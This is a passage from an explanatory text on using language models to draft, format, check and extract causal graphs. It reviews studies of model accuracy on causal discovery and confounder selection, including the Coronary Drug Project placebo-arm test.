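Their results on larger graphs are poor. Across all 35 graphs, the single prompt to GPT-4o made 1.0 errors per true arrow, with 0.68 missed arrows and 0.33 false ones. A blank graph would score exactly 1.0, because it misses every arrow and adds none. Some of the longest answers also hit the output length limit before the list was complete.

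The single prompt thus tends to leave arrows out, which is a serious fault because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. A list of arrows also doesn't show whether the model considered a missing pair and rejected it or never considered it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a prompt that partly fixes this. In a single call, the model lists directions that must exist and directions that cannot, justifies each, and leaves the rest undecided. The prompt covers indirect as well as direct causes, so a "required" direction is closer to a statement about order than to an arrow.

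More recent models still add false arrows. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), graphs generated by models including GPT-5.2 contained more of the true relationships than graphs inferred from data alone, but also more false ones.

### Naming possible third variables

A false arrow from A to C often disappears once someone mentions a third variable, B. *MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) bases its procedure on this. It runs one model as three *personas*, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist. For every ordered pair X and Y, the personas propose third variables that might explain the link and classify each as a common cause of both, a step between them, or a common effect. They score the proposals and vote on which to keep.

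The personas then judge the arrow from X to Y, considering each surviving third variable Z. If Z is a common cause or an intermediate step, they judge whether X would still affect Y with Z held fixed. If Z is a common effect, they judge the arrow without holding Z fixed. If no two personas agree after two rounds, the arrow is left out. Finally, the personas choose one direction for any pair with arrows both ways, and a program breaks any remaining loops by removing the arrows that leave the graph with the best fit to the data.

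Nakada and colleagues designed this procedure to avoid omissions. They reasoned that a later check can delete a false arrow but may never test for a missing one. They compared the procedure with a shorter version in which the model had to think of a third variable and judge the arrow in the same step. On the Sachs data, GPT-5.4 kept on average 10 of the 19 true arrows with the full procedure and between one and two with the shorter version. The full procedure also kept more false arrows, about 19 of a possible 91, compared with two or three for the shorter version. The same tradeoff appeared on all three datasets they used and with GPT-4o.

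On a six-variable weather dataset, the shorter version kept none of the six true arrows. A likely reason is that some intermediate step exists between almost any cause and its effect, so a model that is free to invent one can reject every arrow as indirect. When checking whether an arrow is direct, it makes sense to allow only intermediate steps that are on the study's list. The model should still be free to name possible common causes that nobody measured.

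MaSCoD's full procedure is not clearly the best choice, even by its own standard. On Sachs with GPT-5.4, a rival method that combines a model's judgments with a statistical algorithm also kept 10 of the 19 true arrows, with only about five false ones. MaSCoD's personas had kept about 13 true arrows before the final clean-up, which removed three of them. All these figures are averages of three runs on datasets with 5, 6 and 11 variables.

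### Drafting in stages

A single prompt asks the model to reason about medicine, choose variables, decide arrows and produce tidy output all at once. Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models*, split that work into stages for a San Francisco hospital that wanted to know which changes would shorten patients' stays. Their graphs are unusual. Each one covers a single patient's stay, its nodes are events such as a scan or a social worker's visit, and an arrow means that one event had to wait for another. GPT-5-mini built each graph in five calls:

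1. Reason freely about the patient's course and draft the causal structure.
2. Decide the nodes.
3. Decide the arrows.
4. Write the nodes in a fixed format.
5. Write the arrows in a fixed format.

The early calls are for clinical reasoning, and the later ones are for formatting and double-checking. To find confounders, the model is instructed to start from discharge and from the events that the proposed change would affect, then work backwards through whatever led to each. It is also encouraged to include intermediate events, which make the gaps between events easier to estimate, but discouraged from producing very large graphs. The average graph had 14 nodes and 21 arrows.

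Five members of the hospital's improvement team reviewed graphs for 24 combinations of patient and proposed change. For one change, they endorsed 92% of the model's arrows, and the model had drawn 80% of the arrows they thought belonged in the graph. For the other, the figures were 94% and 86%. In 19 of the 24 cases, correcting the graph made no difference to the estimated time saved.

These figures are much better than any in Babakov and colleagues' comparison, but the task was easier and the grading more lenient. A patient's record has times for most events, and notes often explain why one thing followed another, whereas a general graph has to come from the model's background knowledge. The reviewers corrected the model's graph instead of drawing their own, which makes it easy to overlook a missing arrow. All five reviewers were also co-authors. The team didn't compare the five calls with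 a single call, so the study doesn't show how much the stages helped.

### What the calls cost

The methods need very different numbers of calls. The figure for MaSCoD is the minimum its design allows, with three personas that each propose, score, vote and judge once per ordered pair.

| Method | 11 variables | 63 variables |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole graph | 1 | 1 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 5 | 5 |
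| Breadth-first | about 12 | about 64 |
| One question per pair | 55 | 1,953 |
| One question per trio | 165 | 39,711 |
| Third-variable questions (MaSCoD) | at least 1,320 | at least 46,872 |

Money is rarely the obstacle to drafting a small graph. Vossler and colleagues paid $490 for an experiment that produced 1,531 graphs, or about 32 cents per graph, including the experiment's other calls. Checking the draft is a bigger burden because it takes a person's time. When asked about pairs of variables, GPT-4 added 13 false arrows to the Asia graph, which has eight true ones. If a specialist needs five minutes to reject each false arrow, rejecting all 13 would take more than an hour.

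### Fifteen graphs for one question about statins

In most of these tests, the model receives a finished list of variables, which a researcher starting a study usually doesn't have. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed for Causal Inference?*, tested the harder case, in which the model must supply both the variables and the arrows. They asked for a graph for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease in adults, compared with no treatment.

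Two researchers tried four styles of prompt on GPT-4o: a plain request, one with a published graph as an example, one with step-by-step instructions from a tutorial, and one asking the model to reason step by step. They also gave the plain request to o1, an early reasoning model. They ran each of these five setups three times, producing 15 graphs. Both researchers reviewed every graph and counted how many of the seven factors in a standard heart-risk score it included: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

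Fourteen of the 15 graphs had no loops. The exception had a two-way arrow between statin use and cholesterol, both of which needed a separate node for each date.

No graph included race. American doctors have long used versions of this score that include race when deciding who should get a statin, so race can affect treatment as well as reflect differences in risk.

According to the abstract, more than half of the graphs included six of the seven factors, but the detailed results show seven of 15. The statement is true only of GPT-4o, with seven of 12 graphs. None of o1's three graphs reached six, because all of them also left out cholesterol, a main reason for prescribing a statin. The marking was strict for one graph, which listed LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins mainly lower, but was marked as lacking cholesterol. Counting it would bring the total to eight of 15, just over half.

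The references were worse. Only seven of the 15 runs gave any, and at least four of those seven included a reference that did not exist. In one run, four of ten references were made up, and two of the other six had a wrong name, year or title. In one of o1's runs, only two of six references were both real and correctly cited.

The study measured whether the graphs included the expected variables but did not score the arrows. It covers one heavily researched question and two models from 2024. Current models may well do better on references, but researchers still have to look up plausible citations, and a shared gap like the one about race is hard to notice from the output alone.

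### Writing the request

A good request starts by describing what each variable measures, in whom and when, as in "sleep_q: self-rated sleep quality, 1 to 10, on the night before the exercise week began". Precision helps when it clarifies what the variable is, but other extra detail may not. Long and colleagues raised GPT-3's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67 in one test by changing "alcohol" to "excessive alcohol consumption", but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.58 by changing "cigarette smoking" to "smoking 100 cigarettes a day".

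For up to a few dozen variables, a sensible start is to give the model the whole list in one prompt, then ask, for each arrow from X to Y in the draft, whether X would still affect Y if the listed variables between them were held fixed. With 11 variables and 20 drafted arrows, that takes 21 calls. None of these studies tested exactly this combination, but it avoids asking about pairs in isolation and brings in third variables only for arrows already drafted. A second pass should cover the pairs without an arrow, since the single prompt's errors are mostly missing arrows.

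Running the prompt several times, each in a new conversation, shows which parts of the draft are unstable. In Aziz and Brookhart's test, one run with the tutorial prompt left out cholesterol and another left out gender, so it is better to pool the variable lists than to take a majority vote. For arrows, it helps to count how many runs include each one. An arrow that appears in two of five runs deserves more of an expert's time than one that appears in all five, but agreement among runs of one model is not independent confirmation. Runs can also share an omission, as when all 15 statin graphs left out race.

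Merging runs by majority vote can also create a loop that no single run contained. Suppose one run gives A → B → C, another gives B → C → A, and a third gives C → A → B. Each arrow in the loop A → B → C → A appears in two of the three runs, so the vote keeps all three. The merged graph therefore needs its own check for loops.

Finally, the request should demand a reason for every arrow and every omission. For an arrow, that means a mechanism and a statement that the cause comes first. When the model works from documents, it should quote the passage it relied on, as Vossler and colleagues required, because a simple text search can confirm that the quotation exists. For an omission, one of three reasons usually applies, and they differ in strength:

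- *The order of events rules it out.* Blood sugar at month 3 cannot affect the first prescription. Anyone can check this from the dates.
- *The effect passes entirely through listed variables.* A draft might omit the arrow from semaglutide to stroke because the drug acts only through weight and blood sugar. That is a strong claim, and a cardiologist might well dispute it.
- *No known mechanism connects them.* This is the weakest reason, because it may only reflect how little anyone has written about the pair.

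For a graph with 12 variables, the complete record fits in a table of 66 rows, one per pair of variables, which an expert can read in one sitting. With 63 variables, the table would have 1,953 rows, and few people would read them all. The reasons come from the same model as the arrows, and a model can write a fluent reason for a wrong arrow, but they still give an expert something specific to reject.

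## Turning text into a graph that software can read

A table with one row per pair of variables suits an expert, but a program that finds adjustment sets needs the graph in a fixed format, with exact variable names and arrow directions. Writing that format by hand is dull and easy to get wrong, and a language model does it in seconds. Models can also extract causal claims from many papers, which saves even more time, but the result is a record of what authors wrote and needs more work before it can serve as a causal graph.

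### One graph in five formats

In the earlier example, doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients. Suppose that frailty makes people both more severely ill and more likely to die, and that the hospital doesn't record it. Doctors prescribe by severity alone, so no arrow runs from frailty to the drug. The graph has four variables and five arrows.

An *edge list* has one arrow per line:

```
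frailty -> severity
frailty -> death
severity -> drug
severity -> death
drug -> death
```

A person can check this at a glance, but an edge list has no place for a variable without arrows.

An *adjacency matrix* has a row and a column for every variable. Here a 1 means that the row variable causes the column variable.

| | frailty | severity | drug | death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frailty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
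| severity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some programs use the opposite convention. In the statistical language R, the package bnlearn puts causes in the rows, while pcalg's usual coding puts them in the columns. Reading a matrix the wrong way reverses every arrow. The reversed graph has no loops either, so a loop check won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, someone has to check an arrow whose direction is certain, such as the one from drug to death.

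JSON is a general format for structured data that nearly every programming language can read. A *parent list* in JSON gives the direct causes of each variable:

```
{
  "frailty":  [],
  "severity": ["frailty"],
  "drug":     ["severity"],
  "death":    ["frailty", "severity", "drug"]
}
```

Every variable has an entry, even if it has no causes, so a missing variable is easy to spot.

Graphviz, a free program for drawing graphs, reads this:

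```
digraph {
  frailty [style=dashed]
  frailty -> severity
  frailty -> death
  severity -> drug
  severity -> death
  drug -> death
}
```

The dashed outline around frailty affects only the drawing. It doesn't tell other software that frailty is unmeasured.

DAGitty is a free program that finds adjustment sets and lists the independences a graph implies. Its format has labels for the treatment, the outcome and unmeasured variables:

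```
dag {
  frailty [latent]
  drug [exposure]
  death [outcome]
  frailty -> severity
  frailty -> death
  severity -> drug
  severity -> death
  drug -> death
}
```

Textor (2015), in *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, describes an older format, which a model may produce instead:

```
frailty U
severity 1
drug E
death O

frailty severity death
severity drug death
drug death
```

The letters stand for unobserved, exposure and outcome, and 1 marks an ordinary variable. In the second half, the first name on each line is a cause and the others are its effects. Textor advises writing "patient_sex" rather than "patient sex" in text prepared outside the program, because spaces can cause problems.

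| Format | Programs that read it |
|---|---|
| Edge list | networkx (Python), igraph (R), any spreadsheet |
| Adjacency matrix | bnlearn, pcalg, networkx |
| JSON parent list | No common causal package directly, but a short script converts it |
| Graphviz | Graphviz, and DoWhy, a Python library for estimating causal effects |
| DAGitty | The DAGitty website and the R package of the same name |

The safest approach is to ask the model for only the JSON and have a script convert it to the other formats, because a model that writes each format separately can produce slightly different graphs.

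### Checks that need no causal knowledge

Ordinary code should run the same checks on every graph a model returns:

1. *Every measured variable has exactly the name of its data column.* DoWhy assumes that a variable missing from the dataset is unmeasured. If the model writes "severty", the software treats severity as an unmeasured confounder and ignores the real column.
2. *Every variable appears once.* "Severity" and "severity" are two nodes to a computer.
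3. *Every variable in the protocol appears, and no others do.* A new variable may be a good suggestion, but a person should accept it first.
4. *Every unmeasured variable has a label.* A variable with neither a data column nor a label is an error.
5. *No arrow appears twice, and none runs from a variable to itself.*
6. *No arrow runs backwards in time.* This works only if the file also holds a date for each variable.
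7. *The graph has no loops.*

The usual loop check is *topological sorting*. The program counts the arrows into each variable, removes a variable that has none, deletes its outgoing arrows, and repeats. On the example it works like this:

| | frailty | severity | drug | death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After removing frailty | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After removing severity | – | – | 0 | 1 |
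| After removing drug | – | – | – | 0 |

The program can remove every variable, so the graph has no loops. The order of removal is also a causal order.

Now suppose the model adds an arrow from drug to severity, because the drug makes patients better. Removing frailty leaves severity with one incoming arrow (from the drug), the drug with one (from severity), and death with two. Every remaining variable has an incoming arrow, so the program stops and reports a loop among them. It can't determine which arrow is wrong, and here neither is, because severity needs one node before treatment and another after it. Automatic repairs hide this kind of problem. Textor explains that when a user draws an arrow in DAGitty's editor in the opposite direction to an existing one, DAGitty deletes the old arrow to avoid a loop.

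Rejected output is more useful if the model is given the reason for the rejection. In *CauScientist*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), a model edits a graph one arrow at a time. Code rejects any edit that creates a loop, names a variable outside the dataset, adds an arrow that already exists or deletes one that doesn't. The system records each rejection with its reason and includes the list in the next prompt.

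### From a passage to a list of claims

Extraction starts from documents instead of the model's background knowledge. Take an invented passage: "Patients who slept badly had higher blood pressure. Cutting salt lowered blood pressure but did not improve sleep." Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmpiriGraph-Psy*, split the work into five steps, which would treat the passage as follows:

1. List the variables: sleeping badly, blood pressure, salt, sleep.
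2. Merge names for the same thing, so that "slept badly" and "sleep" become *sleep quality*.
3. Pick out the sentences that state a relationship.
4. Classify each relationship. Sleep quality and blood pressure are associated, salt affects blood pressure, and the study found no effect of salt on sleep.
5. Check each relationship against the text again and correct it.

The passage contains three claims but supports only one arrow. A careless reader, or a model given a careless prompt, would add a second arrow, from sleep to blood pressure.

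Zhao and colleagues tested this on 210 abstracts from six psychology journals, published between the 1960s and 2025. With one plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.528. Describing all five steps in a single prompt raised that to 0.658, and running them as separate calls raised it to 0.694. The best result, 0.736, came from using GPT-5.4 for the first and last steps and GPT-5.2 for the others. Pairs of trained human coders scored between 0.72 and 0.83 against each other, so the best pipeline was at the lower end of human agreement. The scoring matched variables by their position in the graph and ignored their names, which probably raises the models' scores a little. In a manual check of 100 matched pairs, the two variables referred to the same thing in 87.

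Even a perfect score would not make these graphs causal, because Zhao and colleagues put "predicts" in the same category as "affects" and "influences". In psychology, "X predicted Y" often means only that X had a coefficient in a regression. The best pipeline also misclassified about 8% of the associations that human coders had marked, sometimes turning them into directed arrows.

### Reconstructing a paper's diagram

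Extracting a causal graph from a full paper is harder than extracting one from an abstract. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReCITE, a test built from 292 open-access papers that each include a causal diagram. The team removed the diagram and explicit references to it, then asked ten models to rebuild it from the remaining text, typically about 40,000 characters. The prompt included the number of variables. The diagrams had 25 variables and 37 arrows on average.

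Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 (0.535), followed by GPT-5.2 (0.510) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.501). The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (0.295). In an earlier version, which Saklad described in *ReCast*, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest (0.477). The newest of the ten models date from late 2025, and later ones may well do better.

The 0.535 is hard to interpret because it combines variables with arrows, and its precision gives credit for anything that either the diagram or the text supports. Claude's arrows scored as follows when only the authors' diagram counted:

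| Claude Opus 4.5, arrows only | F1 |
|---|---|
| Model chooses the variables | 0.297 |
| Model receives the authors' variable names | 0.551 |

Supplying the variable names nearly doubled the models' score for arrows, though the two arrow scores were computed with different matching methods. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the same variables, at the same level of detail, as the original authors. Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is causal reasoning, because the score rose only from 0.535 to 0.551 when the names were supplied, but the first figure is an overall score and the second covers arrows alone.

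Most of the models' extra arrows had some support in the text. Depending on the model, 67% to 90% of all arrows had such support, but only 17% to 33% appeared in the diagram. The models almost never reversed an arrow they found. Their scores fell by about half from the papers that stated their variables most explicitly to those that left the most unstated.

Most of these diagrams would fail the loop check even if a model copied them perfectly. They come from system dynamics, a field that studies feedback, and 90.4% contain at least one loop. Using a diagram with loops as a DAG requires splitting its variables by date first.

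### Arrows that no document contains

Some systems add causal steps that the text leaves out, such as the changes in rainfall patterns that link climate change to drought. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, asked models to supply these steps for 276 cause-effect pairs from Reddit and X. They compared three methods: writing the whole graph at once, listing separate chains and merging them, and growing chains one event at a time. Listing chains gave the sparsest graphs, with long, detailed paths. Merging graphs from several models produced loops more often.

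To check the arrows, Allein and Moens collected 653 cause-effect pairs from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which link up into 1,560 direct and indirect pairs. Very few generated arrows could be checked this way. In one run on the Reddit pairs, a single model asked for whole graphs produced 981 arrows, of which the reports covered five, all in the right direction. The largest merged set had 76,812 arrows, of which 545 could be checked, and 95% of those were correct. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because an arrow counts as wrong only if the reports connect the same two events in reverse, so false arrows between unrelated events are left out of the calculation.

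*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system whose main pipeline builds a graph from statements written by a language model instead of from documents. It prompts an open model with 80 billion parameters to propose topics, then causal questions about each topic, then short statements that answer the questions. It splits each statement into a cause, a relation and an effect, and joins these into one graph. One run turned 90,016 statements into 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations, some of which, such as "part of", aren't causal.

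That is about one relation per concept, compared with 2.4 arrows per variable in the median health research graph. This is probably because the concepts are long phrases, such as "higher engagement rates than isolated promotional efforts", which few other statements will repeat word for word. The result is closer to a set of separate fragments than to a connected graph. Mahadevan presents the graphs as hypotheses and says that nobody has yet validated them against data. Their size adds no evidence, since every arrow comes from the same model's memory.

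### What an extracted arrow means

An arrow extracted from a document means that a particular source claims A causes B. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) extracts 198,641 such claims from the titles of posts on Reddit's science forum and keeps each claim attached to its title. The graph may contain loops and contradictions because sources disagree. For example, one post says that exercise can prevent depression and another says that it doesn't help.

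Four differences matter when somebody wants to turn such claims into a DAG:

- *The claim may not be causal.* The system extracted a causal link from a title saying that a slow earthquake "indicates" deep movement in the Earth's crust. The earthquake is evidence of the movement and did not cause it.
- *The effect may be indirect*, as in the earlier example of smoking and respiratory disease.
- *The conditions may disappear.* One title says that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy. Without "in infancy", this becomes dangerous advice for an allergic adult.
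- *Denials may be missing.* Only 4.3% of the claims deny a causal link, and many older collections left denials out altogether. Two of those collections contain the claim that vaccines cause autism, while Hagen and colleagues' graph has a claim against it.

The missing denials are a particular problem for causal graphs, because studies that tested for an effect and didn't find one are among the few published grounds for leaving out an arrow. Zhao and colleagues label such results "null". Extraction prompts should cover these results and the size of each study, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

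Each claim should also include an exact quotation and its location in the source, so that a script can catch fabrications like the false references in the statin graphs.

### One word for two variables

*PROMETHEUS* (2026), a successor to DEMOCRITUS that works from documents, keeps many small overlapping models instead of one graph. One stated aim is to find papers that seem to disagree only because they studied different populations or used different measurements. Papers can also seem to agree for the same reason, which is harder to notice.

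In an invented example, a trial in people with rheumatoid arthritis reports that a drug lowers activity. A second study, which follows healthy adults, reports that activity lowers the risk of heart attack. A model extracts both claims correctly, and a script joins them because the names match:

drug → activity → heart attack

The trial measured *disease* activity, mainly the number of swollen joints, six months after the first dose. The second study measured *physical* activity, in minutes of exercise per week. If the two measures have separate names, their arrows don't connect, and no path leads from the drug to heart attacks. If they are merged under one name, the graph has such a path and still passes every automatic check, because the names are valid and there is no loop.

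The false path can then bias an analysis. Suppose a hospital's data have a column "activity" that records exercise in the year before the prescription, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients who exercise little. Exercise is a confounder, so the analyst should adjust for it. But activity is a mediator in the merged graph, so the analyst doesn't adjust for it, and the drug appears to cause heart attacks. The false path even seems to explain this result, since the drug lowers activity and activity protects the heart. A rheumatologist might well want an arrow from disease activity to exercise, because swollen joints make exercise painful, but along that path the drug would protect the heart by reducing disease activity and making exercise easier.

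Failing to merge two names for the same variable is just as harmful. If one paper finds that smoking influences which drug doctors choose, and another that tobacco use causes strokes, the graph needs a single smoking node to show that smoking confounds the drug's effect on stroke. With two nodes, the graph has no back-door path through smoking, so an analyst relying on it has no reason to adjust for smoking.

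Comparing spellings can merge names for different variables and miss names that mean nearly the same thing. Saklad and colleagues found that code for correcting variable names wrongly combined GDP with GNP, which differ by only one letter. Allein and Moens note that their text matching fails to match "heavy rainfall" with "intense precipitation". Letting a model rewrite the names freely is also risky. When Hagen and colleagues tried it, the model turned a title about dogs trained to sniff urine for cancer into one about dogs sniffing out explosives. In human comparisons, the rewritten descriptions scored 0.04 for faithfulness, against 0.82 for the original wording.

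A better procedure is to keep each paper's wording beside the standard name and record what was measured, in what units, in whom and when. A model can fill in these records and propose merges, but a person should approve any merge where the entries differ. This is manageable, since a graph with 12 variables, each drawn from five papers, has 60 definitions to compare.

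## Choosing confounders: the Coronary Drug Project as a test

A script can check that a graph has valid variable names and no loops, but not that it includes the important confounders. To check that, researchers would need to know the true effect in advance, which they almost never do outside experiments. The Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial from the 1960s and 1970s, is an exception, and researchers have used it to test how well language models choose confounders.

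### Inert pills and lower death rates

The trial enrolled 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack, and compared five drugs with a placebo. Clofibrate, a drug that changes the level of fats in the blood, didn't prevent deaths. Within five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to it died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to placebo. But many men skipped pills. Among the men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* explains that this difference could suggest the drug worked in patients who took it.

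The investigators made the same comparison among the men assigned to placebo. Of the 1,813 who took at least 80% of their pills, 15.1% died, compared with 28.2% of the 882 who took fewer. The pills were inert, so the gap of 13.1 percentage points had to come from differences between the men. In 1980 the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics from the start of the trial, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and 9.4 points of the gap remained.

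This result had a lasting influence. Murray and Hernán (2016) write in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that it discouraged researchers from estimating per-protocol effects. Adjusting for 40 variables hadn't made pill-takers comparable with pill-skippers in a large and careful trial, so there seemed little hope of doing it elsewhere.

### The same variables with better dates

Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo arm using 39 of the 40 variables from 1980. They replaced the original linear regression with one designed for yes-or-no outcomes and made two larger changes.

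One problem was how the 1980 analysis handled missed visits. Clinic staff assessed how many pills each man had taken at visits every four months, and the analysis counted a man who missed a visit as having taken none. Men were more likely to miss a visit when they were close to death, so some were recorded as non-takers because they were dying. As with immortal time, the outcome affects the treatment record, and no adjustment set can fix that. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward the last known figure and dropped men who missed three visits in a row.

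The other change was to adjust for illness during the trial. A man whose angina got worse in year two might stop taking his pills then, and measurements from the start of the trial would not show that worsening. The 1980 investigators had no method for using later measurements. Murray and Hernán applied the weighting described earlier for patients who leave a treatment strategy, using 34 of the variables that the trial had measured repeatedly.

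Murray and Hernán (2018) later repeated the analysis in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, using a method that also takes into account the time of each death. The table gives the percentage-point gap in five-year mortality between men who skipped pills and men who took them. The last row is the main version of the 2018 analysis.

| Analysis | No adjustment | Adjusted for starting values | Adjusted for starting and later values |
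|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | – |
| 2016 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The gap fell from 9.4 to 2.5 points with no added variables. About a third of the fall came from the new treatment of missed visits and the different regression, and the rest came from using later values of variables already on the list. This split is uncertain because, in the 2018 analysis, the starting values alone removed most of the gap, and that analysis has very wide intervals. The 95% interval around its final estimate of 0.0 runs from −12.2 to 13.2. The interval around 2.5 is narrower, from −2.1 to 7.0, but still allows a sizeable remaining bias.

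### Why the placebo arm makes a good test

In most observational studies, an analyst who picks the wrong confounders gets a wrong answer and never finds out. Here the right answer is about zero, because a placebo is very unlikely to affect whether someone dies within five years. (For pain, as Murray and Hernán point out, that assumption would be much weaker.)

Experts have also revised the list of confounders several times, so a model's list can be scored against theirs. In the most recent revision, *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (2024), Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues built several graphs in different ways and tested the adjustment set from each on the trial's data. When they adjusted only for baseline values, the estimate stayed biased and barely changed from set to set. When they added later values, the set from the graph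 that began with causes of death did best.

A result near zero doesn't prove that every variable on a list belongs there, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. The lists therefore remain expert opinion, even though the effect is known.

### Asking three models to label 172 variables

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked language models to reproduce these expert judgments. Murray had also worked on the reanalyses and the 2024 revision, so the same person helped create both the test and many of the judgments used to score it.

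The researchers listed 172 candidate confounders, counting some variables separately at the start of the trial and during follow-up. The list included the 1980 confounders, those added in 2016 and 2024, and those that the 2024 experts had considered but dropped. The rest were variables from the trial's records that no earlier study had chosen, such as blood type, short-sightedness and number of children.

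Each prompt described people assigned to "a certain medication X", some of whom chose not to take it, without naming the trial. The question took one of two forms:

- *Direct.* Is this variable a confounder, not a confounder, or are you unsure?
- *Indirect.* Does this variable have a causal effect on death? In a separate call, does it have one on the patient's decision to take X? The possible answers were yes, related but not causally, unrelated, and unsure.

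The main prompts included three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every version ten times, and o1-preview answered each once. The trial was almost certainly in the models' training data. When Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o and Claude about it by name, both mentioned the confounding in the placebo arm without being asked about confounding.

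When asked directly, the models flagged most of the 1980 confounders. They did much worse on those added in 2016, of which only GPT-4o flagged as many as half. They flagged 53–63% of those the experts added in 2024. They were more likely to flag variables that experts had removed than ones that experts had added and kept.

The models flagged far more variables when asked indirectly. Claude flagged 89.5% of variables, compared with 59.9% when asked directly, and o1-preview flagged 93.6%. Both found nearly all the confounders, but also flagged nearly as many of the variables that experts had rejected.

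The answers were also unstable. With the direct question, Claude gave the same answer in all ten runs for 65.1% of variables, and GPT-4o for 63.4%. With the indirect questions, GPT-4o's figure fell to 40.1%. When Huntington-Klein and Murray moved "not sure" from the end of the options to the beginning, which should make no difference, the label changed for 36.7% of variables with Claude and 65.7% with GPT-4o.

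Those last two figures overstate the effect of the order. Huntington-Klein and Murray sorted variables into never, sometimes and always flagged, so a variable that went from ten flags in ten runs to nine counts as changed, and some changes like that would happen without any reordering. The effect of order is clearest in the variables that switched between never and always flagged, which were 4.6% of variables for Claude and 16.3% for GPT-4o.

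### What a flag is worth

Huntington-Klein and Murray describe asking Claude indirect questions as one of the better settings. Claude flagged 80–86% of the variables experts chose and 65–74% of those they rejected. Given 200 candidates, half of them confounders, a model performing at about the middle of both ranges would flag about 83 confounders and 70 non-confounders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
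|---|---|---|
| 100 confounders | 83 | 17 |
| 100 other variables | 70 | 30 |

Of the 153 variables the model flagged, 83 (54%) are confounders, compared with the 50% the researcher could have expected before asking the model. Of the 47 it did not flag, 17 (36%) are confounders, so deleting the unflagged variables would be a serious mistake.

Assuming that half the candidates are confounders is also generous. The experts' final list for the trial has 51 entries, about 30% of the 172 candidates. At that share, a flagged variable is a confounder 34% of the time.

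These calculations are rough because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. An overall flag rate of 89.5% can't be an average of rates between 65% and 86%. The conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures, though, because it follows from the small difference between the two rates.

### Whether the test was fair

The scoring rule for the indirect questions was lenient enough to produce some false flags even when the model made no mistake. A variable counted as a confounder if the model answered "yes" or "related but not causally" to each of the two questions. Among heart patients, almost any sign of poor health is related to both death and skipped pills. Shortness of breath at night, for example, is a symptom of heart failure and may be associated with both, so a model that correctly described it as a symptom would still have flagged it as a confounder.

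The answer key also has problems, so a model could lose marks for reasonable answers. It labels cigarettes per day and insulin use as non-confounders, apparently because the trial recorded them for only some of the men, yet cigarette smoking is on the experts' list and diabetes is a confounder in the 2024 graph. It labels forgetfulness as a non-confounder because it was an expected side effect of one of the active drugs, but a forgetful man on placebo would also miss pills, and the 2024 experts added cognitive status.

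Even with a corrected answer key, the models would do little better than chance. If 20 of the 100 rejected variables in the table were really confounders, and the model had flagged them at the same 83% rate as the other confounders, about 100 of its 153 flagged variables would be correct, or 65%. But 120 of the 200 candidates would then be confounders, so choosing variables at random would be right 60% of the time.

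The prompt also oversimplifies the timing. It describes a single decision to take X, whereas men in the trial decided again every day for five years. A blood test from year two comes after the first decision and before many later ones, so an epidemiologist given the same prompt might fairly answer "not a confounder" or ask which decision to consider. Some questions therefore had no clear right answer, but this doesn't explain the results, since the models readily flagged blood tests from follow-up.

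### Tests on newer models

All three models date from 2024. Huntington-Klein and Murray released their code so others could repeat the test, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models. The closest thing is a different test from May 2026, *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis* by Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk. They asked AI tools for the confounders in a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs and checked the answers against a list of 28 from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments.

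Claude Opus 4.5 found 89% of the 28 confounders, with a precision of 43%. If precision has its usual meaning, the model listed about 58 variables to get 25 right. The wrong ones included insurance status and time since the last relapse, which IQWiG had explicitly excluded. Gemini 3 found only 43% and missed important biomarkers. The two general models invented 22% of their references, similar to the result in the statin study.

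A specialised system limited to regulatory databases found 89% of the confounders, listed none of the excluded variables and invented no references. All three researchers work for an AI company, Pharos Labs. If the databases include IQWiG's own paper, the system could have looked up the answers. Opus 4.5's result is more informative. Like Claude in the older test, it found most of the confounders and added many other variables.

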